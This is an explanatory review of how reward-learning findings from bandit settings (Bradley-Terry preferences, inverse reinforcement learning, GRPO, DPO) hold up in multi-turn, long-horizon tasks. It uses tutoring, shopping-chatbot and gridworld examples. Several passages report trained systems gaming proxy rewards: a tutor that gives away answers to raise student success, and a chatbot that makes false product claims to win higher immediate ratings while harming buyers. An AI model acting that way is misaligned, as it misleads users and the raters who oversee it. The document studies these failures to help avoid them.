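# How often reward-learning findings from bandit settings survive in long-horizon tasks

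## One-step and many-step reward learning

In reward learning, a machine-learning system learns its objective from evidence about what people want instead of from a hand-written scoring rule. The evidence may be demonstrations of a task, choices between two outputs, or scores from an automatic checker. Much of the theory and many of the best-known experiments concern an agent that acts once and receives one score. Chatbots, coding agents and robots act many times in a row, and each action changes the situation they face next. Researchers have tested only some of the one-action results in these longer tasks.

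Suppose a chatbot is trained to give the reply that people prefer in the moment, and a school then uses it as a mathematics tutor in twenty-turn sessions. When a stuck student asks for help, the reply that most people would prefer probably contains the answer, but a good tutor often holds the answer back so that the student can work it out. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) argue in *The Assistance Dilemma* that training on single replies penalises this restraint, because its benefit appears only several turns later. They trained tutors on whole dialogues of up to 22 turns with a simulated student, and gave one reward at the end for the student's improvement on a new variant of the problem. The share of tutor moves that asked the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8%, but requests for independent work fell to zero. Independent work benefits students over several problems, and each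 training dialogue covered only one, so even the longer training did not account for benefits that came after the last turn.

### Contextual bandits and Markov decision processes

A contextual bandit is a mathematical model of a single decision. The agent sees a context, picks an action and receives a reward, and the action doesn't affect which context comes next. The name comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, and papers still call actions "arms". Below, "bandit setting" means any task of this form.

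A Markov decision process (MDP) extends the contextual bandit by letting actions affect later states. It has a set of states (the situations an agent can be in), a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. This is less restrictive than it sounds because the state can always be defined as the entire history so far, and for a chatbot it usually is the transcript. An episode lasts for H decisions, and H is called the horizon. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) draw both models as causal diagrams that differ only in one arrow, from the action to the next state. When H = 1, there is no next state for the action to affect, so the MDP is a contextual bandit. A sequential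 task is one where H is above 1 and actions change later states.

A two-turn tutoring example introduces the remaining terms. The student begins stuck, and on each turn the tutor can either tell or ask. Telling always earns a reward of 1 and doesn't change the student's state. Asking a stuck student earns 0, but with probability 0.8 the student is ready to work alone by the next turn. Asking a ready student earns 3.

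A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each situation. Suppose this tutor tosses a coin between telling and asking on turn one, then takes whichever action earns more reward on turn two. A trajectory is one complete run of situations and actions, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. The Q-value of an action is the total reward expected from that action onwards if the agent follows its policy afterwards. On turn one, telling has a Q-value of 1 + 1 = 2, and asking has 0 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. The value of the opening situation is the average of the two under the coin toss, 2.3. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus this value, so asking has an advantage of +0.3 and telling has one of −0.3, even though telling has the higher immediate reward (1, compared with 0 for asking).

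The occupancy measure of a policy is how often it visits each pair of situation and action. In an average session, this tutor tells a stuck student 1.1 times, asks a stuck student 0.5 times and asks a ready student 0.4 times. Multiplying each count by its reward and adding the results gives the expected return again, 1.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.3. Many papers divide the counts by H so that they sum to 1. If the tutor always asks first, it meets a ready student in 80% of sessions instead of 40%. In a bandit setting, a policy cannot change how often each context arrives.

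### Rewards from comparisons and from demonstrations

People find it easier to compare two answers than to put a number on one, so preference learning usually starts from comparisons. The standard bridge from comparisons to rewards is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assumes that every option has a hidden reward r, and that the probability of choosing a over b depends only on the gap between their rewards:

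P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

In the Bradley-Terry model, two options with equal rewards are each preferred 50% of the time. The option with the higher reward is preferred 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 88% when it is 2. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the zero point of the reward scale.

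*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used the formula to train InstructGPT. Labellers ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. The developers then trained a reward model, a network that outputs one score for a prompt and reply, to raise the probability that the formula assigned to the labellers' choices. They set the zero point by shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. Labellers disagreed with one another in more than a quarter of cases, so a rule that left no room for chance would have fitted their choices badly.

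The Bradley-Terry assumption is restrictive because it gives each response a single hidden reward, which cannot represent circular preferences (a over b, b over c, c over a). Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, state the assumption for a contextual bandit, with the prompt as context and the response as action. They also present a more general model that allows circular preferences. It has no hidden reward, only a probability that one response beats another. Neither model requires a one-step task, since the two things compared can be whole conversations instead of single replies, as in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024).

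Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations instead. It looks for a reward function that would explain a competent person's behaviour, usually assuming that the person chose better actions more often. In a bandit setting, each choice bears directly on the reward of the chosen action, but in a sequential task the person may have chosen an action for what it led to. An expert in the two-turn session would ask the stuck student first. An observer who read that choice as a one-step decision would wrongly conclude that asking earns more than 1, when it earns 0 and the expert chose it for its Q-value.

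### Why language-model training counts as a bandit problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to comparisons and then trains a language model to produce replies that score higher. The InstructGPT team described their training environment as a bandit because it presents a random customer prompt, takes one response, scores it and ends the episode. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the label fits because the next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the model's last reply, and because the reward model scores the reply as a whole. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, write preference training as a Markov decision process (MDP) with a horizon of 1. They contrast this with agent training, which has a longer horizon and a state that changes under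 uncertainty.

The reply itself, however, is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token affects the choice of the next. Unusually, the transitions in this sequence are deterministic, since the next state is the old text with one token appended. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that the whole process reduces to a single decision because of this determinism and because, in practice, the reward model's score arrives only with the last token. *REBEL* (2024) also treats the full token sequence as one arm and notes that the number of arms grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible replies of a hundred tokens. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the bandit view appeals mainly because the learner need not explore how the environment behaves, but it cannot directly use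 rewards shaped to guide the model partway through a reply.

Once a user answers, the transitions become random. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about its simulated student, who may respond to the same hint in different ways. Steps in such a dialogue can still be counted in tokens, but *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) observes that this mixes two kinds of transition. Most transitions add one token, but the one at the end of each turn adds a whole block of text that the model did not write. *Turn-PPO* treats each full reply as one action instead. *ATPO* (2026), on medical dialogue, keeps both levels by nesting a token process inside every turn.

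Agents that use tools need a further unit, the environment step. *Agent-R1* (2025) treats one round of interaction with the environment as the basic action. A coding agent that runs thirty commands before it answers its user completes one conversational turn and thirty steps, and uses perhaps several thousand tokens. The table applies each way of counting to a tutoring session with twenty tutor replies of a hundred tokens each.

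| Unit | One action | What comes next | Horizon of the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated reply (bandit) | a whole reply | an unrelated prompt | 1, in twenty separate episodes |
| Token | one token | the text plus that token; at the end of a turn, the student's words too | 2,000 |
| Turn | a whole reply | the transcript plus the student's answer | 20 |
| Environment step | one tool call or move | whatever the environment returns | 20 without tools, more with them |

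The phrase "long horizon" is unclear unless the unit is stated. A model that writes a 2,000-token proof in one reply has a long token horizon but a turn horizon of 1, and its success is no evidence that it can cope with an unpredictable user. Turns can also be counted in different ways. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues capped their dialogues at 16 turns but included the student's turns in that count, so the tutor made about eight decisions.

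### What changes when H exceeds 1

The most basic change is that the agent's actions partly determine the situations it faces later. As training changes the policy, the policy may reach situations that are rare or absent in the reward model's training data, a mismatch known as distribution shift. Mistakes can also affect later steps, whereas a bad reply in a bandit setting lowers only one reward and leaves the next prompt unchanged. In Sokoban, a puzzle that Li and colleagues use for training, the player pushes boxes towards targets and cannot pull them back, so one careless push can spoil every later move. Over a long task, small errors can lead to more errors, a problem known as compounding error.

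Judgements also change in many-step tasks, where a rater can give one outcome label to a whole trajectory or a step label to each step. Outcome labels raise the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which actions deserve the credit for an outcome. Lang and colleagues explain why step labels, though they look like the easy solution, can mislead. A chatbot that lacks information may do best to ask a clarifying question, but a rater who sees only the question cannot know how the user will respond or how much better the eventual answer will be.

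Their experiment supports the argument, but much more strongly for the larger models. They trained teacher models for conversations with a simulated student, some on ratings of single turns and some on comparisons of complete conversations. The raters of single turns were told to consider the effect on the whole conversation. Gemini Ultra, which had also supplied the preference labels, then judged the results. With 3-billion-parameter models, it chose the teacher trained with a conversation-level reward model 82% of the time. With 770-million-parameter models, that teacher's advantage nearly vanished, at 55%.

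Judging the whole conversation does not guarantee a good tutor either. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues rewarded their tutor only for the student's ability to solve the problem after the dialogue, it gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, up from 29.3% before training. The student's success was a proxy reward, which training optimises in place of what people actually want, and telling the answer was the easiest way to raise it. A sufficiently strong penalty for poor teaching reduced that rate to 5.4%, but the gain in the student's solve rate also fell, from 36.2 to 21.2 percentage points.

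But a longer horizon does not make every problem harder. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2020) bounds regret, the total reward an agent forgoes while learning, in tasks with S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps each. In a contextual bandit, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(SAK). The paper proves that a sequential learner can keep its regret to the order of √(SAK) + S²A, with H adding only logarithmic factors. The first term dominates once K exceeds about S³A. The result assumes that rewards are non-negative and total at most 1 per episode, and that the transition rule is the same at every step. If the rule varies between steps, an extra factor of √H is unavoidable. The agent also observes its rewards directly, so the result does not cover rewards inferred from human choices.

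### Four verdicts

Four labels describe whether a bandit finding survives in sequential tasks. A finding *held* if a proof or a matched test extends it to sequential tasks without new conditions. A matched test compares a short and a long horizon while keeping the method, data source and measure the same. A finding *held under a stated condition* if it survives only when a known further requirement is met, as with the bound on total reward in Zhang and colleagues' theorem. A finding *broke* if a counterexample, a proof or a matched test shows that it fails in sequential tasks. A finding is *not tested* if there is no evidence of any of these kinds, even if it seems likely to extend.

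Theorems and experiments from bandit settings fail to carry over in different ways. A theorem fails when its conclusion depends on an assumption that sequential tasks violate, and one can often see exactly where. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method for language models, samples several responses to one prompt and credits each with its score minus the group average. In a bandit setting, the average estimates the value of the prompt, so the credit estimates the advantage. In a sequential task, the average still estimates the value of the opening situation, even when it is used to credit actions taken much later. In the two-turn session, that value is 2.3, while the value once the student is ready is 3. A tutor that asks the ready student therefore receives a credit of 0.7, although the true advantage is 0 because its policy always asks there.

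*SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the clipped updates GRPO takes from an older algorithm, PPO, cannot remove this error. When GRPO uses these updates, each one is guaranteed to improve the policy only if the episode has one turn, the whole reply counts as one action, and the method leaves out GRPO's division by the spread of scores in the group. A particular multi-turn run may still improve without the guarantee. To avoid the faulty assumption, Hu and colleagues update the last turn first and work backwards, treating each turn as a bandit problem, and recover a convergence proof.

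When an experimental result doesn't hold at a longer horizon, the cause is harder to find because the task, the data and the judge have often changed too. Li and colleagues saw GRPO training collapse repeatedly on Sokoban and on a simulated shopping site. That fits the analysis in *SeeUPO*, but both tasks are multi-turn, and the collapses could have come from the number of turns, the long reasoning texts or the small models. Separating these causes would require running the same training with one turn and with many.

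## What choices reveal about reward in one step and in many

An observer who sees the expert tutor start by asking a stuck student a question cannot tell what the immediate reward for asking is. More data does not help, because even someone who knew the exact probability of every action in every situation could not work out the rewards. In a bandit setting, those probabilities would determine the rewards almost completely.

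### Demonstrations

An expert who always takes the best action reveals which action is best but not by how much. Theorists therefore often study an expert who acts with entropy-regularised optimality, which means maximising expected reward plus a bonus for the entropy, or randomness, of its own choices. If the bonus has a weight of 1, the expert's best policy in a bandit setting is

π(a|x) = e^r(x,a) / Σ_b e^r(x,b)

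where x is the context, a is the action taken and the sum runs over all the actions b. With two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again. Taking logarithms gives

r(x,a) = log π(a|x) + c(x)

The term c(x) is the logarithm of the sum, so it is the same for every action in that context. An observer cannot learn c(x), but it never affects a choice. If an expert picks one action 73% of the time and the other 27%, the rewards of the two actions differ by about 1, whatever c(x) is.

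In a sequential task, the expert weighs Q-values instead of immediate rewards, so log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of state s, including future entropy bonuses. The Q-value is the immediate reward plus γE[V(s')]. Here s' is the next state, E averages over the states that the action may lead to, and γ is a discount factor, a number up to 1 that shrinks rewards for each step of delay. Combining the two equations gives

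r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

The observer can estimate the policy π and the transition rule by watching for long enough, but not the value function V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for any function substituted for V, the formula gives a reward under which that function is the true value function and the observed policy is optimal.

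In both settings, n states and k actions give nk rewards, and the policy supplies n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves n numbers free. In a bandit setting, each free number shifts all the rewards in one context by the same amount. In a sequential task, the expected discounted value of the next state, γE[V(s')], differs between actions that lead to different states, so the observer cannot tell which action has the higher immediate reward.

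Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Going left gives a reward of 0 and leads to a room where the only action gives 10 and ends the episode. Going right gives 1 and ends the episode immediately. Without discounting, an expert goes left 99.99% of the time. An observer who sets the value function V to 0 everywhere will infer rewards of about 0 for going left, about −9 for going right and 0 for the action in the room. The table shows how an agent would behave under the true and inferred rewards, first in the original layout and then after someone closes the room, so that going left gives 0 and ends the episode.

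| Reward function | Left | Right | Room | Goes left, original layout | Goes left, room closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | 10 | 99.99% | 27% |
| Inferred with V = 0 | −0.0001 | −9.0001 | 0 | 99.99% | 99.99% |

The error is harmless in the original layout because it cancels over an episode. Any two rewards that fit the same policy differ by φ(s) − γE[φ(s')], where φ is the difference between their value functions. The φ term added at each step cancels, on average, the one subtracted at the step before, so only φ of the starting state remains. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged. But E[φ(s')] was computed with the old transition rule. Once the transitions change, the terms no longer cancel, and the agent in the example keeps walking towards a closed room.

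This is a serious limitation, because a main reason to infer a reward instead of copying the policy is to predict behaviour in a changed environment. Cao and colleagues also observe that many IRL methods implicitly assume the demonstrator is myopic, which amounts to assuming that V is constant. These methods therefore treat a sequential task as a series of bandit problems.

The same paper gives conditions under which an observer can recover the reward up to one constant for the whole task. In one case, the observer watches two experts who share a reward but face different transition rules or use different discount factors. The two environments must be "value-distinguishing", meaning that no pair of non-constant value functions produces the same adjustment to the reward in both. Such a pair would have to satisfy one equation for each state and action with only two unknowns per state, so the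 requirement usually holds if the actions have varied effects. If the environments are too alike, however, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the recovered reward.

A known deadline can also help identify the reward. At the last step, the expert has nothing left to plan for except any final reward, so its choices reveal the differences in reward between actions, as in a bandit setting. Its earlier choices then determine the constant still missing for each state. This requires that the reward not change over time, that the observer know the final reward, and that the agent be able to reach every state at a common time and vary how long it spends in each. In a deterministic task where the agent can stay put at the start and reach every state within d steps, a horizon of d + 1 environment steps is enough. Rewards that depend only on the state are easier to recover,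 but recovering them still requires conditions on how the states connect.

Cao and colleagues illustrated the problem with a random task of 10 states and 5 actions. They gave the observer the exact transition rule and the optimal policy for γ = 0.95. From six random starting points, their fitting procedure reproduced the policy almost perfectly but got the reward wrong. When they also gave the observer the optimal policy for γ = 0.25, the procedure recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

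*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues, 2019) uses many environments instead of two. In its sepsis-treatment task, built from patient records, fixed traits such as age and weight affect both the reward and how a patient responds. The method learns a mapping from traits to rewards that explains the experts' behaviour across contexts. For patients with new combinations of traits, it did better than directly copying the doctors' actions. The theory assumes that the mapping is linear.

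Longer horizons also require more data. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies the more modest goal of estimating the whole set of rewards compatible with an expert's behaviour, and proves that the number of samples required grows with the cube of the horizon (H³). Doubling the horizon multiplies that bound by eight.

In bandit settings, an entropy-regularised expert's choices reveal every difference in reward between actions in the same context. This finding *held under a stated condition* in sequential tasks, where the observer needs either a second, sufficiently different environment or one of the structural assumptions above.

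### Demonstrators who are still learning

A beginner's choices may reveal more about reward than those of an expert who has settled on the best action, because the expert's choices don't show how bad the other actions are. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) describe the inverse bandit problem, in which an observer sees which arms a learner pulls, but not the rewards it receives, and tries to estimate each arm's average reward.

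Successive arm elimination, a learning algorithm, pulls each remaining arm in turn and drops an arm once its average reward falls behind the best by more than a margin. The margin shrinks as the pulls accumulate, so an observer who knows it can estimate how much worse an arm is than the best from when the learner drops it. With 10,000 pulls in total, the standard margin, and rewards between 0 and 1, an arm that the learner drops after pulling it 295 times is worse than the best by about 0.5, while one dropped after 1,842 pulls is worse by about 0.2.

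Guo and colleagues prove that the error in estimating an arm's reward cannot, in general, shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the expected number of times the learner pulls that arm. A learner that pulls bad arms less often is therefore harder to learn from. Their estimators match this rate up to a logarithmic factor for both successive elimination and the widely used upper-confidence-bound method, which is about as well as one could do by averaging the hidden rewards. They also ran the upper-confidence-bound method on simulated battery experiments, with 20 charging protocols as the arms and battery lifetime as the reward, and the estimates of lifetime improved as the experiment went on.

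How much an observer can infer about rewards from a learner's choices depends on how the learner explores. A learner that pulls arms at random for a fixed period and then commits to the apparent best reveals almost nothing about the sizes of the rewards, because its exploration doesn't respond to them. The observer must also know which algorithm the learner uses. Without the exact constants in the algorithm's margins, the observer can recover the gaps between the arms' rewards only up to a common scale.

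Even with ten thousand pulls, a bandit task is a series of one-step episodes, because the learner's knowledge changes from pull to pull but the arms do not. Later extensions have mostly stayed within that limit. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022) infer how doctors' beliefs about liver transplants changed over the years, assuming that one allocation does not affect which patients and organs arrive next. They leave other transition rules to future work. *IBCB* (2024) covers learners that update their policy in batches, again in contextual bandits. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) still described the inverse problem as much less studied than the forward one, even for bandits.

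Work on sequential tasks began earlier and from different assumptions. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) assume that the learner changes its policy in the direction that most increases its expected return. They look for the reward that best explains each change and bound the error for a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. More trajectories from each version of the policy reduce the error, but observing more versions cannot remove all of it.

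Their theorem also requires that different feature weights change the policy in different ways, which rules out the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues describe. If two rewards differ by φ(s) − γE[φ(s')], the difference changes every policy's return by the same amount. Both rewards therefore move a gradient-based learner in the same direction at every stage, and an observer who watches the whole learning process in one environment cannot tell them apart.

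In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) model the reward with a neural network instead of a weighted sum, assuming a known and small learning rate. They tested the method on one 7-by-7 grid, using 5,000 trajectories of 15 environment steps. A new policy trained on the inferred reward averaged 57.8, compared with 57.5 for the original agent. These similar scores do not establish that the inferred reward is correct, because both policies ran in the same grid, where a wrong reward can produce the right behaviour. The paper's error bound covers the copied policies but not the reward.

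The inverse-bandit guarantee requires only a single run of an exploring learner. Nobody appears to have extended it to tasks where actions change later states, so its verdict is *not tested*.

### Preferences: reward collected or mistakes made

Comparisons add a further uncertainty because the observer must also guess what people are comparing. In sequential tasks, raters often see short segments of behaviour instead of whole trajectories. The usual assumption is the partial-return model, in which people compare the total reward within each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, contrast this model with the regret model, in which people compare how far each segment departs from optimal behaviour.

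Both models use the Bradley-Terry formula, but the partial-return model applies it to summed rewards and the regret model to summed optimal advantages. Optimal advantages measure each action against the best possible policy instead of the agent's current one. They are 0 for the best action in any state and negative for every worse action.

Suppose a rater compares one step left with one step right at the fork. The partial-return model uses only the immediate rewards, 0 for left and 1 for right, and predicts that the rater will prefer left 27% of the time. The regret model uses optimal advantages, which are 0 for left and 1 − 10 = −9 for right, and predicts a 99.99% preference for left. If going left led to no later reward, the task would be a bandit problem and both models would predict 27%. They would also agree if the left segment continued until the agent collected the 10 in the room.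 Knox and colleagues note that, in general, the two models coincide when transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. Two replies to the same prompt, scored once, always meet the equivalent conditions.

The regret model seems closer to how people judge. Knox and colleagues tested both models on human preferences in 2022 and found that the regret model fitted them better and needed fewer labels. In one of their examples, two segments each contain two steps with a reward of −1 per step, but only one heads efficiently towards the goal. The partial-return model predicts that people will choose each segment equally often, although most would presumably favour the efficient one.

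If people do judge by regret, software that assumes partial return will wrongly treat optimal advantages as rewards. At the fork, it would infer a reward 9 higher for left than for right, almost exactly the wrong reward that the observer inferred from demonstrations. The consequences are similar too. Knox and colleagues prove that using exact optimal advantages as rewards preserves the optimal policies in the same task. The highest advantage in every state is 0, so no later gain can justify choosing a lower one now.

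Learned scores contain errors, however, and comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine their zero point. The zero point matters a great deal if the agent can choose when to stop, because a small positive score on every step would let it earn unlimited reward by walking in circles, and a negative score would make it hurry to finish.

One experiment measured the damage using preferences generated from the regret model in 90 small grid worlds. Its 1,080 runs varied in the number of preferences (10, 100 or 1,000), the segment length (one or two environment steps) and whether the simulated rater's choices were noisy. Each run compared an agent that took the action with the highest learned score at every step with one that treated the scores as rewards and maximised their sum. The agents performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the better agent could be predicted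 from whether any loop in the grid had a positive total score and whether the truly best policy ended the episode.

Including segments in which the agent remains in the end state at zero reward brought the best score in each state closer to 0, but it did not reach 0. A standard learning algorithm learned faster from the scores than from the true reward, because the scores already take account of the future. The regret model generated all the preferences, so these experiments show what happens if people judge by regret, not whether they do. The experiments also kept the transitions fixed, so they did not test the case in which the mistake should do the most harm.

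In a bandit setting, comparisons reveal differences in reward whichever of the two models of how raters choose is right. In sequential tasks, that finding *held under a stated condition*: either the compared segments must start in the same state and run to the end of a deterministic episode, or the developers must know which model the raters follow.

Knox and colleagues apply the same distinction to chatbots. They argue that a multi-turn dialogue is not a bandit problem, because each reply affects what the user writes next. Yet the developers of several prominent chatbots trained them to maximise the score of each reply separately, which amounts to setting γ to 0. Knox and colleagues call this decision unexplained. When every segment is a single reply, the same reward model fits the data whatever the value of γ, so the data cannot justify the decision either, even though changing γ often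 changes which policy is best.

The same training makes sense under the regret model, because the learned score is then an optimal advantage and choosing the reply with the highest score is right for any γ. The developers could keep their code and only interpret the score differently. But this works only if raters can tell how each reply will affect the rest of the conversation, and Lang and colleagues' results with larger models suggest that raters of single turns often cannot.

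### What a rater can see

A rater who judges a reply by its consequences has to predict them, and the reply itself can distort that prediction. If a shopping chatbot falsely says a television has 8K resolution, the purchase looks better to the customer and to anyone rating the chat. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose having a language model simulate what the customer does next and how it turns out, then showing the rater this outcome before they give feedback. The simulation may be inaccurate, but it doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so raising false expectations doesn't improve the chatbot's rating.

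They built a simulated marketplace in which the chatbot could see the features of three products and the customer had to ask about them. A customer's true utility was −1 for a product that failed the stated requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer and rater, and generated 10,000 training comparisons.

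When a Llama-2-7B chatbot learned from feedback given right after the chat, its satisfaction ratings rose throughout training while its true utility fell below zero. Both rose when the feedback was given after the simulated outcome. The same pattern appeared when a Llama-3-8B chatbot recommended restaurants or advised on courses.

Two hundred recruited participants then each shopped with one of two Llama-3-8B chatbots. Both were trained for the study by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the product.

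| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

Someone who looked only at the first row would have judged the two chatbots equally good. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes, but showed no significant correlation for the other. How far a rater's first impression can be trusted therefore depends on the policy being rated, and training changes that policy.

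In a bandit setting, a rater who sees the reply can in principle see everything that matters. The assumption that an immediate rating measures a reply's worth failed in an experiment by Liang and colleagues, where the user acted on the reply and the outcome came later. The experiment varied the timing of the feedback but kept the length of the task fixed, so it provides a counterexample but does not show how the problem grows with the horizon. Each episode involved a short chat and one decision, with an outcome that was easy to simulate. Liang and colleagues expect that processes with many stages will need simulations that adapt as events unfold, and leave these to future work.

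## When a policy can stand in for a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method behind the chatbots that Liang and colleagues tested on human shoppers, fits a policy directly to comparisons without a separate reward model. This works in a bandit setting because the best policy's probabilities determine the rewards up to one constant per prompt, so a developer can read rewards off the fitted policy's probabilities. In longer tasks, DPO is exact only if nothing random happens between the agent's actions.

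### The derivation for a single reply

RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref, which is normally the model as it was before preference training. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write out the steps that follow. For a prompt x and a reply y, the best policy is

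π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) over all replies and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The original paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), notes that Z(x) is expensive to estimate. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both replies answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. If y_w is the preferred reply and y_l the other one, then

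P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). DPO adjusts the policy to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

Suppose β is 1, the reference policy picks each of two replies half the time, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The best policy picks them 73% and 27% of the time, so the log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62. Adding log Z, which is 0.62, recovers the rewards exactly. Without Z, a developer still knows the rewards differ by 1, which is enough to compare the replies.

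Z cancels only when a rater compares two replies. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) explains that when a rater scores a single reply, Z stays in the formula and the developer has to learn it.

### Tokens and tools

A language model picks each token partly for what can follow it, so the log-ratio of a single token reflects more than that token's reward. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that at every step the best policy satisfies

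β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s)

where s' is again the next state and V now includes future penalties. When the steps are added up, the intermediate values cancel and the final state has a value of 0, so only the value of the starting state s₀ is left:

total reward = V(s₀) + sum of β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) over all steps

V(s₀) now replaces β log Z(x) and cancels in the same way if both trajectories start from the same prompt and run to the end. The trajectories can have different numbers of tokens.

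The right-hand side of the one-step equation is an optimal advantage, the quantity that people compare in the regret model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO loses nothing by learning advantages instead of rewards, because the two give the same preferences between complete replies. If log-ratios behave like advantages, searching for text with a high probability under the trained model should resemble searching for text with a high reward. The researchers tested this on a model trained to summarise Reddit posts. Keeping the five most likely partial summaries at each step, instead of one, raised the model's win rate by 10–15%. Wider searches produced much longer and worse summaries.

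The same argument covers agents that use predictable tools. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, trained models that solve math problems by writing code, reading its output and continuing. The code determines the output, so the values still cancel. The only change is leaving the tool's output out of the sum, because the model did not choose those tokens. Several rounds of training on fresh comparisons, based on whether the final answer was right, raised a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set. These gains are over a model trained on worked solutions, so they don't show how DPO compares with training on a separate reward model.

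Changing the penalty can bring back the problem of Z. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) penalises changes in the occupancy measure instead of changes in action probabilities. Every step then adds the same constant, so the constants don't fully cancel when two trajectories of different lengths are compared. The method removes the remainder by reweighting the steps, giving early ones the most weight.

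Longer trajectories may be harder to train on even when the formula is exact. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) derives upper bounds on how sharply the DPO gradient can change and how noisy its estimates can be, and both bounds grow in proportion to H. Because these are worst-case bounds, actual training may go better.

### A user who may answer in different ways

When the next state is random, the agent can choose an action only for the average value of the states that might follow. The state that actually follows may be better or worse than that average. Xiong and colleagues show that the difference stays in the formula:

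total reward = V(s₀) + sum of β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + sum of (V(s') − E[V(s')])

The last sum measures luck. Two conversations that start from the same prompt can have different luck, so it does not cancel.

The two-turn tutoring session from the first section shows the effect. Telling earns 1, asking a stuck student earns 0 but makes the student ready with probability 0.8, and asking a ready student earns 3. Suppose β is 1 and the reference tutor always chooses between telling and asking with equal probability, so V(s₀) is 1.87. The table compares the true reward of three sessions with the reward that the best policy's log-ratios imply.

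| Session | True total reward | V(s₀) plus log-ratios | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell, then tell | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Ask, student becomes ready, ask | 3 | 2.64 | +0.36 |
| Ask, student stays stuck, tell | 1 | 2.45 | −1.45 |

In both sessions that open with a question, the tutor then gives the best available second reply. A rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model will prefer the lucky session 88% of the time, because its total reward is 2 higher. The best policy's log-ratios imply a preference of only 55%. To fit the rater's choices, DPO has to change the policy, even though the tutor could not have done better in either session. Both sessions share the opening question, so this comparison can only change the probabilities of the second replies, which get the credit or blame for how the student reacted.

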